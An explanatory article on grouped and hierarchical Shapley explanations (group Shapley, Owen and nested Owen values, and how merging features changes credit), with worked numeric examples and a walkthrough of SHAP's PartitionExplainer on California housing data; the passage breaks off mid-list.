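# Grouped and hierarchical Shapley explanations in machine-learning practice

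## Shapley values, groups and hierarchies: the definitions

Lloyd Shapley published the Shapley value in 1953 as a rule in cooperative game theory for dividing what a group earns among its members. Machine-learning researchers later used it to measure how much each input contributes to a model's numerical output. In 2017 Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee brought several earlier methods together under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) and released a software library, which made the method popular. The plain version gives each input column, or feature, its own share of the credit. But analysts often want credit for groups of features, or they arrange the features in a tree of nested groups, and then the shares depend on the grouping as well as on the model.

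### One prediction as a game

Suppose a bank's model $f$ estimates the probability that an applicant will default on a loan. It returns 30% for one applicant, with feature values $x^*$, and averages 10% over all applicants. The Shapley value divides this gap of 20 percentage points among the features. The size of the gap depends on which average is used. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2021), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, point out that LIME, another well-known explanation method, compares a prediction with the average for similar people only, so its scores account for a different gap.

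A player is a unit that receives credit, for now a single feature. A coalition $S$ is a set of players that count as present while the others count as absent. The contribution function $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the players in $S$ are present. If $N$ is the set of all $M$ features, then $v(N) = f(x^*)$, the actual prediction, and $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction. For the coalitions in between, the analyst has to choose how to represent absent features, and more than one choice is reasonable.

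Suppose the model has only two features, income and age. In percentage points, let $v(\varnothing) = 10$, $v(\{\text{income}\}) = 16$, $v(\{\text{age}\}) = 12$ and $v(\{\text{income, age}\}) = 30$. Income adds 6 points if it comes before age and 18 if it comes after. The difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ is the marginal contribution of player $i$ to coalition $S$. The Shapley value is the average of a player's marginal contributions over both orders, so income gets 12 points. Age adds 2 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes second, so it gets 8. The two values sum to 20 points, which is $v(\{\text{income, age}\}) - v(\varnothing)$.

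For $M$ features the recipe is the same. Put the features in some order $\pi$, switch them from absent to present one at a time, and note how much $v$ changes at each step. Then average over all $M!$ orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{\pi} \Big[ v(\mathrm{pre}_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{pre}_\pi(i)) \Big],$$

where $\mathrm{pre}_\pi(i)$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in the order $\pi$. Many orders share the same set of predecessors. If that set is $S$, its members can stand in $|S|!$ different orders before $i$, and the remaining features in $(M-|S|-1)!$ orders after it. Collecting equal terms gives the form that most papers print, a sum over coalitions:

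$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!} \Big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \Big].$$

With three features, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions of one other feature, and 1/3 for the coalition of both others. Each coalition size therefore has the same total weight. This is a choice, and *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which instead weights all coalitions equally and so gives more total weight to the middle sizes, which have more coalitions.

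The usual defence of the Shapley weights is that they follow from four axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, with nothing left over.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every coalition get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never changes $v$ gets zero.
- Linearity: if one contribution function is the sum of two others, its shares are the sums of theirs, so an analyst can explain the average of several models by averaging their explanations.

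Only the Shapley value satisfies all four axioms. They are defined in terms of $v$, not directly in terms of $f$. A feature that the model ignores may still change $v$, depending on how the analyst represents absent features.

### Two ways to represent absence

A model needs a number in every input column, so the analyst can't leave a feature out and has to mask it, replacing its value with one that represents its absence. The simplest replacement is a fixed baseline such as zero. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, show how arbitrary that can be. In their example, a linear model gives the same prediction whether its gender column codes men as 0 or as 1. Against a baseline of zeros, however, being male gets a credit of 0 under the first coding and −10 under the second.

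Most practitioners therefore average over many replacement values. The marginal expectation keeps the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and draws the absent ones from the whole population, whatever the present ones are:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x^*_S, X_{\bar S})\big],$$

where $\bar S$ is the set of absent features. To estimate it, take a background dataset, usually the training data, paste the applicant's present values into every row, run the model on each row and average the outputs. Kotsiopoulos, Miroshnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling*, work out the accuracy: the error shrinks with the square root of the number of rows, so halving it takes four times as many. Pasting breaks the link between present and absent features, and some of the resulting rows describe nobody. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal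 Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the example of a child under 16 with a driving licence. The model still returns a number for such a row, but no training data stand behind it.

The conditional expectation respects the link. It draws the absent features only from cases that match the applicant on the present ones:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid X_S = x^*_S\big].$$

The conditional expectation excludes the licence-holding child, but calculating it exactly requires a separate conditional distribution for each coalition, and analysts seldom know any of them. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose estimator that Lundberg and Lee proposed, is meant to estimate the conditional expectation but assumes that features are independent, so it estimates the marginal expectation instead. The two expectations are equal if the features are in fact independent.

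Near-duplicates show how far apart they can be. Suppose the bank holds two records of income, $X_1$ from the tax office and $X_2$ from the application form, both scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, with correlation $\rho$. For a linear model $f(X) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X_1 + \beta_2 X_2$ the marginal expectation gives each record its own term, $\phi_j = \beta_j x^*_j$. Under the conditional expectation Rozenfeld derives

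$$\phi_1 = \beta_1 x^*_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_2 x^*_1 - \beta_1 x^*_2\big), \qquad \phi_2 = \beta_2 x^*_2 + \frac{\rho}{2}\big(\beta_1 x^*_2 - \beta_2 x^*_1\big).$$

Suppose now that the model uses only the application form, with $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 10$, and that both records equal 1 for this applicant, with $\rho = 0.98$. The marginal values are 0 for the tax record and 10 for the form, while the conditional values are 4.9 and 5.1. The tax record receives 4.9 because it nearly determines the form's value, so when only $X_1$ is known, the expected prediction is already 9.8 above average. This does not violate the dummy axiom, because $X_1$ changes $v$ even though it never changes $f$.

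Rozenfeld rejects the conditional expectation altogether for this reason, arguing that with two features the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal calculations, one in which $X_1$ influences $X_2$ and one in which $X_2$ influences $X_1$, and that nothing in the data supports either. But marginal values can be unstable. If the bank retrains the model and the coefficient of 10 lands on the tax record instead, the prediction hardly changes for nearly every applicant, yet the marginal values jump from (0, 10) to (10, 0), while the conditional values only move from (4.9, 5.1) to (5.1, 4.9). Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021) prove a general version of this instability in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*. Rozenfeld's argument is decisive for someone who wants to know how changing an input affects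 the output, but it has less force when the aim is to find which facts about the applicant carried the information behind the prediction, as it is when Aas and colleagues use the conditional expectation.

### Why practitioners group features

The most obvious reason is the amount of computation. $M$ features have $2^M$ coalitions, and a direct calculation with the marginal expectation runs the model once for every coalition and every background row. With 20 features and 100 rows, that is about 105 million runs for one applicant. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for exact values at around ten features. *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026) notes that the general problem is at least #P-hard, which means nobody knows a fast general method for solving it. For ensembles of decision trees, one version of the TreeSHAP algorithm computes exact marginal values, relative to the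 background data, in polynomial time. For other models, practitioners usually sample coalitions and accept some error.

An explanation with 400 entries is hard to read, even if computing it is easy. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) describes models in which engineers derive many features from a few original data sources. A loan officer would find one score for "payment history" much more useful than separate scores for sixty transformations of the same payment record.

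Dependence between features also makes the list misleading. If the bank had ten nearly identical income records instead of two, and together they accounted for 10 points, the conditional expectation would give each record about 1 point, and an unrelated feature worth 2 points would rank first. The marginal expectation produces the same ranking if training has spread the coefficient evenly over the records. Miroshnikov and colleagues describe this effect in models with many dependent features, where informative features fall to the bottom of the ranking and less useful independent ones rise.

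Jullum and colleagues suggest grouping features either by practical meaning or by statistical dependence, using a clustering method for the latter. In a model of house prices, groups based on meaning might be the building, its luxury amenities and the locality. They see no gold standard and recommend trying several groupings on the same prediction. Treating every column as its own player is also a grouping, and no more neutral than the others. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) gives the example of a model with features A, B and C, where C is an exact copy of B. Under the conditional expectation, an analyst can treat the same model as a function of A and B alone. The value of B in this two-player game differs from its value in the three-player game and, in general, from the total for B and C.

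### Group Shapley values and summed Shapley values

The remaining definitions differ in the orders in which they allow features to be switched on. Suppose the bank's model has four features: current-account balance, savings balance, income and age. The flat Shapley value treats each feature as its own player and averages over all 24 possible orders. We can also divide the features into a money group (both balances and income) and a group that contains only age. In general, let $\mathcal{P} = \{G_1, \dots, G_K\}$ be a partition of the $M$ features into $K$ groups, and for any set $R$ of groups, let $Q_R$ be the set of all features in those groups.

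The group Shapley value treats each group as one player. All its members are present or all are absent:

$$\phi_{G_k} = \sum_{R \subseteq \mathcal{P} \setminus \{G_k\}} \frac{|R|!\,(K-|R|-1)!}{K!} \Big[ v(Q_R \cup G_k) - v(Q_R) \Big].$$

This is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features, and all four axioms still hold. In the bank's example, only two orders remain, money before age and age before money. Game theorists call the game among the groups the quotient game. Putting 50 features into 5 groups reduces the sum for each player from $2^{49}$ terms to $2^4 = 16$, a factor of more than $10^{13}$.

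Naudot and colleagues warn that group scores from different partitions are not directly comparable, because each partition creates a new game. They also warn that an analyst cannot tell from a high score alone whether several members matter individually or a strong effect appears only when the members are present together.

The summed Shapley value starts from single features. It computes the flat value of each and adds up the members of the group:

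$$\phi^{\text{sum}}_{G_k} = \sum_{i \in G_k} \phi_i.$$

All 24 orders count here, including those in which age comes between the two account balances. Jullum and colleagues call this quantity post-grouped Shapley, and Miroshnikov and colleagues call it the trivial group explainer. In general it differs from the group Shapley value, although Jullum and colleagues prove that the two agree for certain models and data. They see no reason to prefer the sum, because it takes longer to compute and is not a Shapley value of the game among groups. That seems a little too strict, because an analyst who already has the flat values can sum them under any partition without running the model again, whereas every new partition needs a new calculation of the group Shapley values. With hundreds of features and no fast algorithm, though, the flat values take too long to compute.

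### Owen values

A group Shapley value says nothing about the members. Guillermo Owen's value of 1977 gives credit to single players while it keeps the other groups whole. For a feature $i$ in group $G_k$,

$$\mathrm{Ow}_i = \sum_{R \subseteq \mathcal{P} \setminus \{G_k\}} \; \sum_{T \subseteq G_k \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|R|!\,(K-|R|-1)!}{K!} \cdot \frac{|T|!\,(|G_k|-|T|-1)!}{|G_k|!} \Big[ v(Q_R \cup T \cup \{i\}) - v(Q_R \cup T) \Big].$$

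The outer sum runs over sets of other groups, each wholly present or absent, and the inner sum runs over subsets of the feature's own group, which may be partly present. Equivalently, the Owen value is an average over the feature orders in which the members of each group are adjacent. The bank's example has 12 such orders, because the three features in the money group can be arranged in 3! ways and age can come before or after them. The order current account, age, savings, income is excluded because age splits the money group.

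Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe the idea behind the Owen value as bargaining in two stages. The groups first play the quotient game among themselves, and the members of each group then divide what their group has won, with the Shapley value as the rule at both stages. The axioms differ from those of the Shapley value only in their treatment of symmetry. Equal contributions guarantee equal credit only within a group, so two features in different groups may contribute identically and get different credit. A further axiom requires equal totals for groups that contribute equally. Together with efficiency, the dummy axiom and linearity, these requirements uniquely determine the Owen value (*Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures*, 2015). The Owen value equals the flat Shapley value if every group has one member or if one group contains everything.

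The Owen value takes more computation than the group value but less than the flat Shapley value. With 50 features in 5 groups of 10, each feature's Owen value requires $2^4 \times 2^9 = 8{,}192$ marginal contributions, compared with about $5.6 \times 10^{14}$ for its flat Shapley value.

The Owen values of a group's members add up to the group's Shapley value:

$$\sum_{i \in G_k} \mathrm{Ow}_i = \phi_{G_k}.$$

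This holds because the members of a group come directly one after another in each allowed order. When their marginal contributions are added, the intermediate values of $v$ cancel, leaving $v$ just after the whole group minus $v$ just before it, which is the group's marginal contribution in the quotient game. Every order of the groups occurs equally often, so the averages match too. Flat Shapley values generally lack this property because other features can come between the members.

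### Nested Owen values

Groups often contain smaller groups whose members are more closely related. In the bank's example, the two account balances are more closely related to each other than to income. Owen raised this possibility in 1977. *Weighted Shapley hierarchy levels values* (Besner, 2018) quotes the passage, in which some members of a union belong to a clan and act together against the rest. In 1989, Eyal Winter developed the suggestion into a value for any number of levels. *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* presents it as an extension of both the Shapley and the Owen value. *Implementation of the Levels Structure Value* (Vidal-Puga, 2002) illustrates the structure with the European Parliament, whose members belong to parties, and parties of similar ideology belong to larger alliances.

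For features, the levels form a feature tree $\mathcal{T}$, a hierarchy that splits the full set into ever smaller groups down to single features. Let $\Pi(\mathcal{T})$ be the set of orders in which every group at every level of the tree stays together. The nested Owen value, which many papers call the Winter value, is

$$\psi_i = \frac{1}{|\Pi(\mathcal{T})|} \sum_{\pi \in \Pi(\mathcal{T})} \Big[ v(\mathrm{pre}_\pi(i) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{pre}_\pi(i)) \Big].$$

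This formula differs from the one for the flat Shapley value only in which orders it includes. In the bank's tree, the two balances form a pair inside the money group, which leaves 8 of the 24 orders. The order (current account, income, savings, age) was allowed for the Owen value but is now excluded, because income separates the two balances.

The machine-learning literature uses these names loosely. The documentation for SHAP's PartitionExplainer uses the term "Owen values", but Fulop (2024), in *Levels Structures for Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, shows that the explainer computes a special case of nested Owen values.

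Exact computation takes far fewer evaluations of $v$ with a deep tree than with a flat list. Rashid and colleagues show that a balanced binary tree of depth $d$ needs on the order of $4^d$ evaluations. This is exponential in the depth, as they say, but only quadratic in the number of features, because the tree has $2^d$ features at the bottom. For 1,024 features that means about a million evaluations, whereas the flat formula involves $2^{1024}$ coalitions. A million model runs is still a lot for one explanation, and practical methods usually stop well before the bottom of the tree.

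The rule about sums holds at each level of the tree. For a group at the top level, the members' nested Owen values add up to its group Shapley value. For a group further down, the members' values add up to the nested Owen value that the group would receive as a single player, with the tree above it unchanged.

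## A three-feature game in which grouping reverses the ranking

With only three features, the group Shapley value and the summed Shapley value can rank different parts of an input as most important. Suppose $v$ is 1 when feature 3 is present with feature 1, feature 2 or both, and 0 otherwise, and that feature 1 adds 0.1 whenever it is present. Features 1 and 2 are substitutes because only one of them has to be present with feature 3. Fulop uses the same game without the 0.1 to represent an image model in which either of two visual features will do.

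| Coalition | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 |

The six orders give the flat Shapley values:

| Order | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
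| Average | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.667 |

An analyst who adds the values of features 1 and 2 gets 0.433 and concludes that feature 3, with 0.667, matters more than the pair.

Treating {1,2} as a single player leaves two orders. If the pair comes first, it adds 0.1 and feature 3 then adds 1. If feature 3 comes first, it adds nothing and the pair then adds 1.1. The pair's group Shapley value is (0.1 + 1.1)/2 = 0.6, and feature 3 gets (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. The pair now ranks above feature 3, although the model and the masking are the same as before.

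The Owen value divides the pair's 0.6 between its members. It averages each feature's contributions over the four orders in which features 1 and 2 are adjacent. Feature 1 gets (0.1 + 0.1 + 1.1 + 0.1)/4 = 0.35, feature 2 gets (0 + 0 + 0 + 1)/4 = 0.25, and feature 3 again gets 0.5. Feature 3 loses credit because it added 1 in both of the excluded orders, (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1).

The size of the bonus matters less than it may seem. With a bonus of $b$ in place of 0.1, the pair's summed value is $1/3 + b$ against 2/3 for feature 3, while its group value is $1/2 + b$ against 1/2. The two methods therefore rank the pair and feature 3 differently for any $b$ between 0 and 1/3. At $b = 0$ grouping lifts the pair from half of feature 3's credit to an equal share, and Fulop considers this closer to how the model works. That is reasonable for someone who already thinks of features 1 and 2 as one thing.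 But an analyst could pair the features in other ways, and the Owen values then look quite different:

| Grouping | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | 0.267 | 0.167 | 0.667 |
| {1,2}, {3} | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| {1,3}, {2} | 0.35 | 0 | 0.75 |
| {2,3}, {1} | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

If features 1 and 3 form a group, feature 2 gets no credit, because it adds nothing when the other two are both absent or both present. In the last row, feature 2 ranks above feature 1, although feature 1 adds 0.1 more than feature 2 to every coalition that contains neither.

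### When all the features are necessary

Merging can also reduce a group's credit. If a game's value is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, whichever feature comes last adds the 1. Each flat value is therefore 1/3, and the values of features 1 and 2 sum to 2/3. Once these features are merged, the pair comes last in one of two orders, so its credit falls to 1/2. The two features are complements, since neither is of any use without the other.

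*The Shapley Group Value* (Flores, Molina and Tejada, 2014) shows that if all $n$ players are necessary and $c$ of them merge while the rest stay single, the merged player gets $1/(n-c+1)$, whereas the members' flat values sum to $c/n$. With nine of ten features merged, these are 0.5 and 0.9. The paper also shows that three of the four axioms that characterise the group Shapley value hold for the summed Shapley value as well. The fourth only fixes what a group receives when every player is necessary. Setting that amount to $1/(n-c+1)$ yields the group value, and setting it to $c/n$ yields the sum. An analyst can therefore choose between the two methods by deciding which amount makes sense for the data. If the nine features are transformations of a single payment record, 0.5 seems right, but if they are nine facts that the bank collected separately, 0.9 is easier to defend.

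### Splitting interaction dividends

Both results follow from a rule about interaction dividends, which the economist John Harsanyi introduced in 1959. The interaction dividend $d(T)$ is the part of $v$ that appears only when all members of the set $T$ are present. We calculate it from the smallest sets upwards, each time subtracting what the smaller subsets already account for:

$$d(T) = v(T) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subsetneq T} d(R).$$

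In the first game, $d(\{1\}) = 0.1$, $d(\{1,3\}) = 1$ and $d(\{2,3\}) = 1$. For all three features together, the formula gives $1.1 - 0.1 - 1 - 1 = -1$. The remaining dividends are zero. The $-1$ corrects a double count, because the pairs {1,3} and {2,3} are each worth 1, but having both is worth only 1.

The flat Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the features in its set, a standard result that appears in Casajus and Takeng (2024), *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*. Feature 1 gets $0.1 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 0.267$, feature 2 gets $1/2 - 1/3 = 0.167$, and feature 3 gets $1/2 + 1/2 - 1/3 = 0.667$. The group Shapley value splits each dividend equally among the groups that have at least one feature in the set. The pair {1,2}'s share of the $-1$ falls from two-thirds to a half, so the pair gets $0.1 + 1/2 + 1/2 - 1/2 = 0.6$. In the game where all three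 features are necessary, the only dividend is +1, so the same change in share lowers the pair's value.

For a group $G$ in any partition, let $g(T)$ be the number of groups that $T$ touches. The difference between the two kinds of credit is

$$\phi_G - \phi_G^{\text{sum}} = \sum_{T:\, T \cap G \neq \varnothing} d(T)\left[\frac{1}{g(T)} - \frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|}\right].$$

The bracket is zero for a single feature and for any pair. If both members of a pair are in $G$, the group gets the whole dividend under either rule, and if only one is, it gets half under either rule. Grouping therefore cannot change a group's total unless $v$ contains an interaction of at least three features. Even then, the interaction must include unequal numbers of features from the groups it touches. Four features split two and two between two groups give $1/2 - 2/4 = 0$, but a split of three and one gives $1/2 - 3/4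 = -1/4$ for the group with three. The effects of several uneven interactions may still cancel.

Nested Owen values apply the equal split again at every level of the tree. *Harsanyi support levels solutions* (Besner, 2021) gives the exact rule: the whole dividend is divided equally among the top-level branches that contain at least one member of $T$, and each branch's share is divided the same way within it, down to the single features. Suppose the bank's model has a dividend of 8 percentage points that appears only when age, income and both account balances are present. The flat Shapley value gives each feature 2 points. In the bank's tree, age splits off from the money group at the top, so it gets 4 points. Income gets half of the remaining 4, and each balance gets 1. Age receives four times as much as the savings balance only because of its place in the tree. A dividend that involves only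 two features is split equally between them in any tree.

### Correlated data and a linear model

Grouping makes no difference to a linear model with independent features, because the model has no interactions. Aas and colleagues show that each feature's Shapley value is then $\beta_j(x^*_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$. This is also the feature's dividend as a single feature, and the dividends of all larger coalitions are zero. The same holds for correlated features under the marginal expectation.

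*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) shows, for two features, how the conditional expectation differs. When only $X_1$ is present, its effect includes an extra term, proportional to its covariance with $X_2$, for what $X_1$ reveals about $X_2$. Once $X_2$ is also present, its value no longer has to be estimated from $X_1$, and the correction appears as a pairwise dividend. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls such an interaction redundant rather than synergistic. Three correlated features usually produce three-way corrections too, which are the terms that grouping can move.

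Suppose the bank's model uses only the savings balance, with a coefficient of 10. The data also contain two identical income records, each with a correlation of 0.5 with savings. Every feature is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and equals 1 for this applicant. Knowing one or both income records raises the expected prediction by 5. Knowing savings raises it by 10 in total, whether or not the income records are also known. The single-feature dividends are 5, 5 and 10, the three pair dividends are each −5, and the three-way dividend is 5.

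The two income records have a summed value of 3.33 and a group value of 2.5. Income adds 5 points if at least one record comes before savings in the order in which features are added, and otherwise adds nothing. With two separate records that happens in two-thirds of the orders, and with one merged record it happens in half. Ten separate copies would raise the summed value to about 4.5, while the group value would stay at 2.5. This is a good reason to group near-duplicates before using the conditional expectation on data that contains many of them.

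If income and savings were independent, the three-way dividend would be zero, and summing and merging would give the same total. The two records would still be perfect copies, so the strength of the correlation inside a group is a poor guide to whether grouping will change its total. Here, that depends on how the two records relate to a feature outside the group.

### When merging pays

The copies also upset the pattern of the first two games. They are perfect substitutes, yet merging lowers their credit. Flores and colleagues restate a theorem that Ilya Segal published in 2003 and that covers both situations. It measures the complementarity of two players $i$ and $j$, given a coalition $S$ of others, as

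$$v(S \cup \{i,j\}) - v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S \cup \{j\}) + v(S).$$

Positive complementarity means that each player adds more when the other is present. If adding an outside player to a coalition never raises the pair's complementarity, merging never lowers their credit. If adding one never lowers the complementarity, merging never raises their credit. In the first game, the complementarity of features 1 and 2 is 0 without feature 3 and −1 with it, so merging raises their credit. For the two income records, it is −5 without savings and 0 with it, so merging lowers their credit. If some outsiders raise the complementarity and others lower it, the theorem does not apply, and one has to calculate the effect of merging directly.

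Complementary players can also gain by merging. Knudsen and Østerdal (2005), in *Merging and splitting in cooperative games*, give an example with four identical players, in which coalitions of one, two, three and four players are worth 1, 3, 6 and 9. No player adds less because another is present. Each player has a Shapley value of 2.25, so any two get 4.5 in total, but they get 4.67 if they merge. The dividends of single players and pairs are 1, those of triples are 0 and that of all four players is −1. Merging reduces the pair's share of the −1 from a half to a third, which accounts for the whole gain.

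In their second example, merging lowers the players' credit instead. Three identical players are worth 1 alone and 2 in pairs, while all three together are worth some $a$ above 3. The Shapley values of two players sum to $2a/3$, but the two get only $(a+1)/2$ after merging. Conversely, the merged player gains by splitting in two. In a model, an engineer who stores one input as two columns, both necessary for the same interaction, would therefore increase the input's summed credit without changing any prediction.

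Derks and Tijs (2000), in *On merge properties of the Shapley value*, looked for conditions under which merging is safe. One of them, in the form that Flores and colleagues give it, is that every set with a positive dividend either lies wholly inside the merging group or has at most one member in it. The reason follows from the splitting rule. Take a set of $t$ players, $k$ of them in the merging group, and leave everyone else single. The merger changes the group's share of that set's dividend by

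$$-\,d(T)\,\frac{(k-1)(t-k)}{t\,(t-k+1)},$$

which is zero when $k = 1$ or $k = t$ and otherwise has the opposite sign to the dividend. Under the condition, only negative dividends can move, and moving them helps the group. The first game satisfies it, since its positive dividends belong to {1}, {1,3} and {2,3}.

In voting games, the same merger can help or hurt depending on the rules. Haller (1994), in *Collusion Properties of Values*, studied proxy agreements, in which one voter acts for two. In some weighted voting games, the agreement lowers the pair's combined Shapley value. It never does so in one-person-one-vote games, leaving aside quorums of one vote or of all votes. With five voters and a quorum of three, for example, the agreement raises the pair's combined value from 0.4 to 0.5.

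So an analyst can't find the most important group by collecting the features with the highest flat values. Flores and colleagues illustrate this with the network behind the Jemaah Islamiyah bombing in Bali, where a coalition's worth depends on the links among its members. The four highest-ranked individuals were Samudra (0.358), Muklas (0.048), Feri (0.032) and Azahari (0.012). Yet Samudra and Azahari were the second most valuable pair (0.392), while Samudra and Feri ranked fifteenth (0.350). Samudra already had all of Feri's direct contacts, so Feri added little to a group that included Samudra.

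### The Banzhaf value as a remedy

The Banzhaf value seems to avoid the reversal, because merging two players never changes their combined Banzhaf value. In the first game, feature 1 adds 0.1, 0.1, 1.1 and 0.1 to the coalitions ∅, {2}, {3} and {2,3}, so its Banzhaf value is the equally weighted average, 0.35. Feature 2 gets (0 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.25, and feature 3 gets (0 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. The values for features 1 and 2 sum to 0.6, the same as the merged pair's value.

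The values 0.35 and 0.25 are the Owen values from before. When every group in a tree splits in two, Rashid and colleagues calculate the Owen credit by averaging, at each level, over the cases where the sibling branch is present and absent. This averaging gives the four coalitions equal weight for features 1 and 2, as the Banzhaf value does.

However, the Banzhaf value preserves only the pair's combined credit, which stays at 0.6 when features 1 and 2 merge. Feature 3's credit drops from 0.75 to 0.5, putting it behind the pair, so the ranking reverses just as it does with the Shapley value. The total also drops from 1.35 to 1.1, which means that without groups the Banzhaf scores don't add up to the 1.1 they are meant to explain.

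This again follows from how dividends are shared. The Banzhaf value gives each of the $t$ players in a set $T$ a share $d(T)/2^{t-1}$ of the dividend $d(T)$, so two of them together receive $d(T)/2^{t-2}$. If those two merge, the set has one player fewer, and each player in it receives $d(T)/2^{t-2}$. The merged player gets what the two received together, but every other player's share doubles. In the first game, feature 3's share of the −1 dividend goes from −0.25 to −0.5.

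The guarantee doesn't extend to larger groups either. When three features are all necessary, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, and merging all three raises their combined credit from 3/4 to 1. Merging two players at a time preserves the sum of each pair, but the first merger changes the third player's credit. The guarantee for pairs is therefore of little use for an image region with hundreds of pixels.

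According to Casajus and Takeng, Ehud Lehrer proved in 1988 that only the Banzhaf value preserves every merged pair's credit and agrees with the usual division in two-player games, where the Shapley and Banzhaf values coincide. *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value* (Casajus, 2010) shows that the dummy axiom can replace the condition on two-player games. The Banzhaf value violates efficiency, so no rule can satisfy both efficiency and the dummy axiom while preserving the credit of merged pairs.

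Giving up the dummy axiom alone does not solve the problem. Knudsen and Østerdal prove that if a rule always distributes the full total and does not depend on the players' names, some merger must change the merging players' combined credit. Their proof assumes the opposite, that mergers never change combined credit, and uses a game with three players. Alone, players 1 and 2 are worth 1 each and player 3 is worth 2. Players 1 and 2 are worth 4 together, either of them is worth 3 with player 3, and all three are worth 6.

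Merging players 1 and 2 leaves a two-player game in which the merged player is worth 4, player 3 is worth 2, and the two together are worth 6. The same game results from merging two of three identical players who are worth 2 each, 4 in pairs and 6 together. The three identical players must get 2 each, so the merged player gets 4. In the original game, players 1 and 2 therefore share 4 equally, and player 3 gets the remaining 2.

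Merging players 2 and 3 instead gives a two-player game in which the merged player is worth 3 alone, player 1 is worth 1 alone, and the two are worth 6 together. The same game results from merging three of four identical players, where each player is worth 1 alone, any two are worth 2, any three are worth 3, and all four are worth 6. Each of the four must get 1.5, so the merged player gets 4.5, but players 2 and 3 got only 4 between them in the original game.

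## House prices in California: SHAP's PartitionExplainer

PartitionExplainer is the SHAP library's tool for computing nested Owen values. It works with any model, and if the analyst doesn't supply a feature tree, SHAP builds one from the data. SHAP's *Simple California Demo 2.0* applies it to a dataset of California districts. An XGBoost model, which adds up the outputs of 100 decision trees, predicts the median house price in each district from eight features: median income, house age, population, latitude, longitude, and the average numbers of rooms, bedrooms and occupants per household. Eight features have only 256 coalitions, so SHAP can also compute the flat Shapley values exactly, which lets us see how the feature tree changes the results.

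### How SHAP builds the tree

By default, SHAP uses the correlation distance between two features, $1 - r$, where $r$ is their correlation. The distance is 0 for perfectly correlated features, 1 for uncorrelated features and 2 for perfectly negatively correlated features. SHAP joins the two closest features into a group, then repeatedly joins the closest two features or groups until one group contains every feature. The code in SHAP's *Simple Boston Demo*, an older demonstration, uses complete linkage, which defines the distance between two groups as the largest distance between a feature in one and a feature in the other. Each step joins two features or groups, so every group in the finished tree splits in two.

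Fulop lists the first coalitions that the explainer evaluates on the California data. They imply this tree:

| Top-level group | Next split | Below that |
|---|---|---|
| income, occupants, population, longitude | {income, occupants} and {population, longitude} | single features |
| house age, rooms, bedrooms, latitude | {house age} and {rooms, bedrooms, latitude} | latitude, then rooms and bedrooms |

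Rooms and bedrooms stay together until the last split, which makes sense because large houses have more of both. Latitude and longitude separate at the first split, even though a model needs both to locate a district. California runs from north-west to south-east, so the two coordinates have a strong negative correlation and a distance close to 2.

SHAP's developers suggest using the correlation distance in most cases, but the software also accepts 21 other distance measures or a ready-made tree. For example, an analyst could build a tree from $1 - |r|$, which would place latitude and longitude close together.

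SHAP can also cluster features by how redundant they are for predicting the target. Two features are close if they share much of their power to explain the target, measured by $R^2$. SHAP's *Exact explainer* describes this method as often helpful for tabular data and applies it to a census dataset with income as the target. Only marital status and relationship (a person's role in the family) share more than half of their explanatory power. The sign of a correlation no longer matters with this method. But it groups features that can replace each other, so it may not group latitude and longitude, because each is most useful in combination with the other.

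### The recursion

The explainer first runs the model with every feature present and with every feature absent. The difference between the two outputs, $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$, is the total it divides among the features. Each run evaluates one coalition and can take 100 predictions, because SHAP by default fills in absent features from up to 100 background rows and averages the outputs.

At each step the explainer has a group $T$, which splits into $T_1$ and $T_2$, and a set $Q$ of features outside $T$ that are present. It already knows $v(Q)$ and $v(Q \cup T)$. Two more runs give $v(Q \cup T_1)$ and $v(Q \cup T_2)$, and with them four contributions:

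- $T_1$ with its sibling absent: $v(Q \cup T_1) - v(Q)$
- $T_1$ with its sibling present: $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q \cup T_2)$
- $T_2$ with its sibling absent: $v(Q \cup T_2) - v(Q)$
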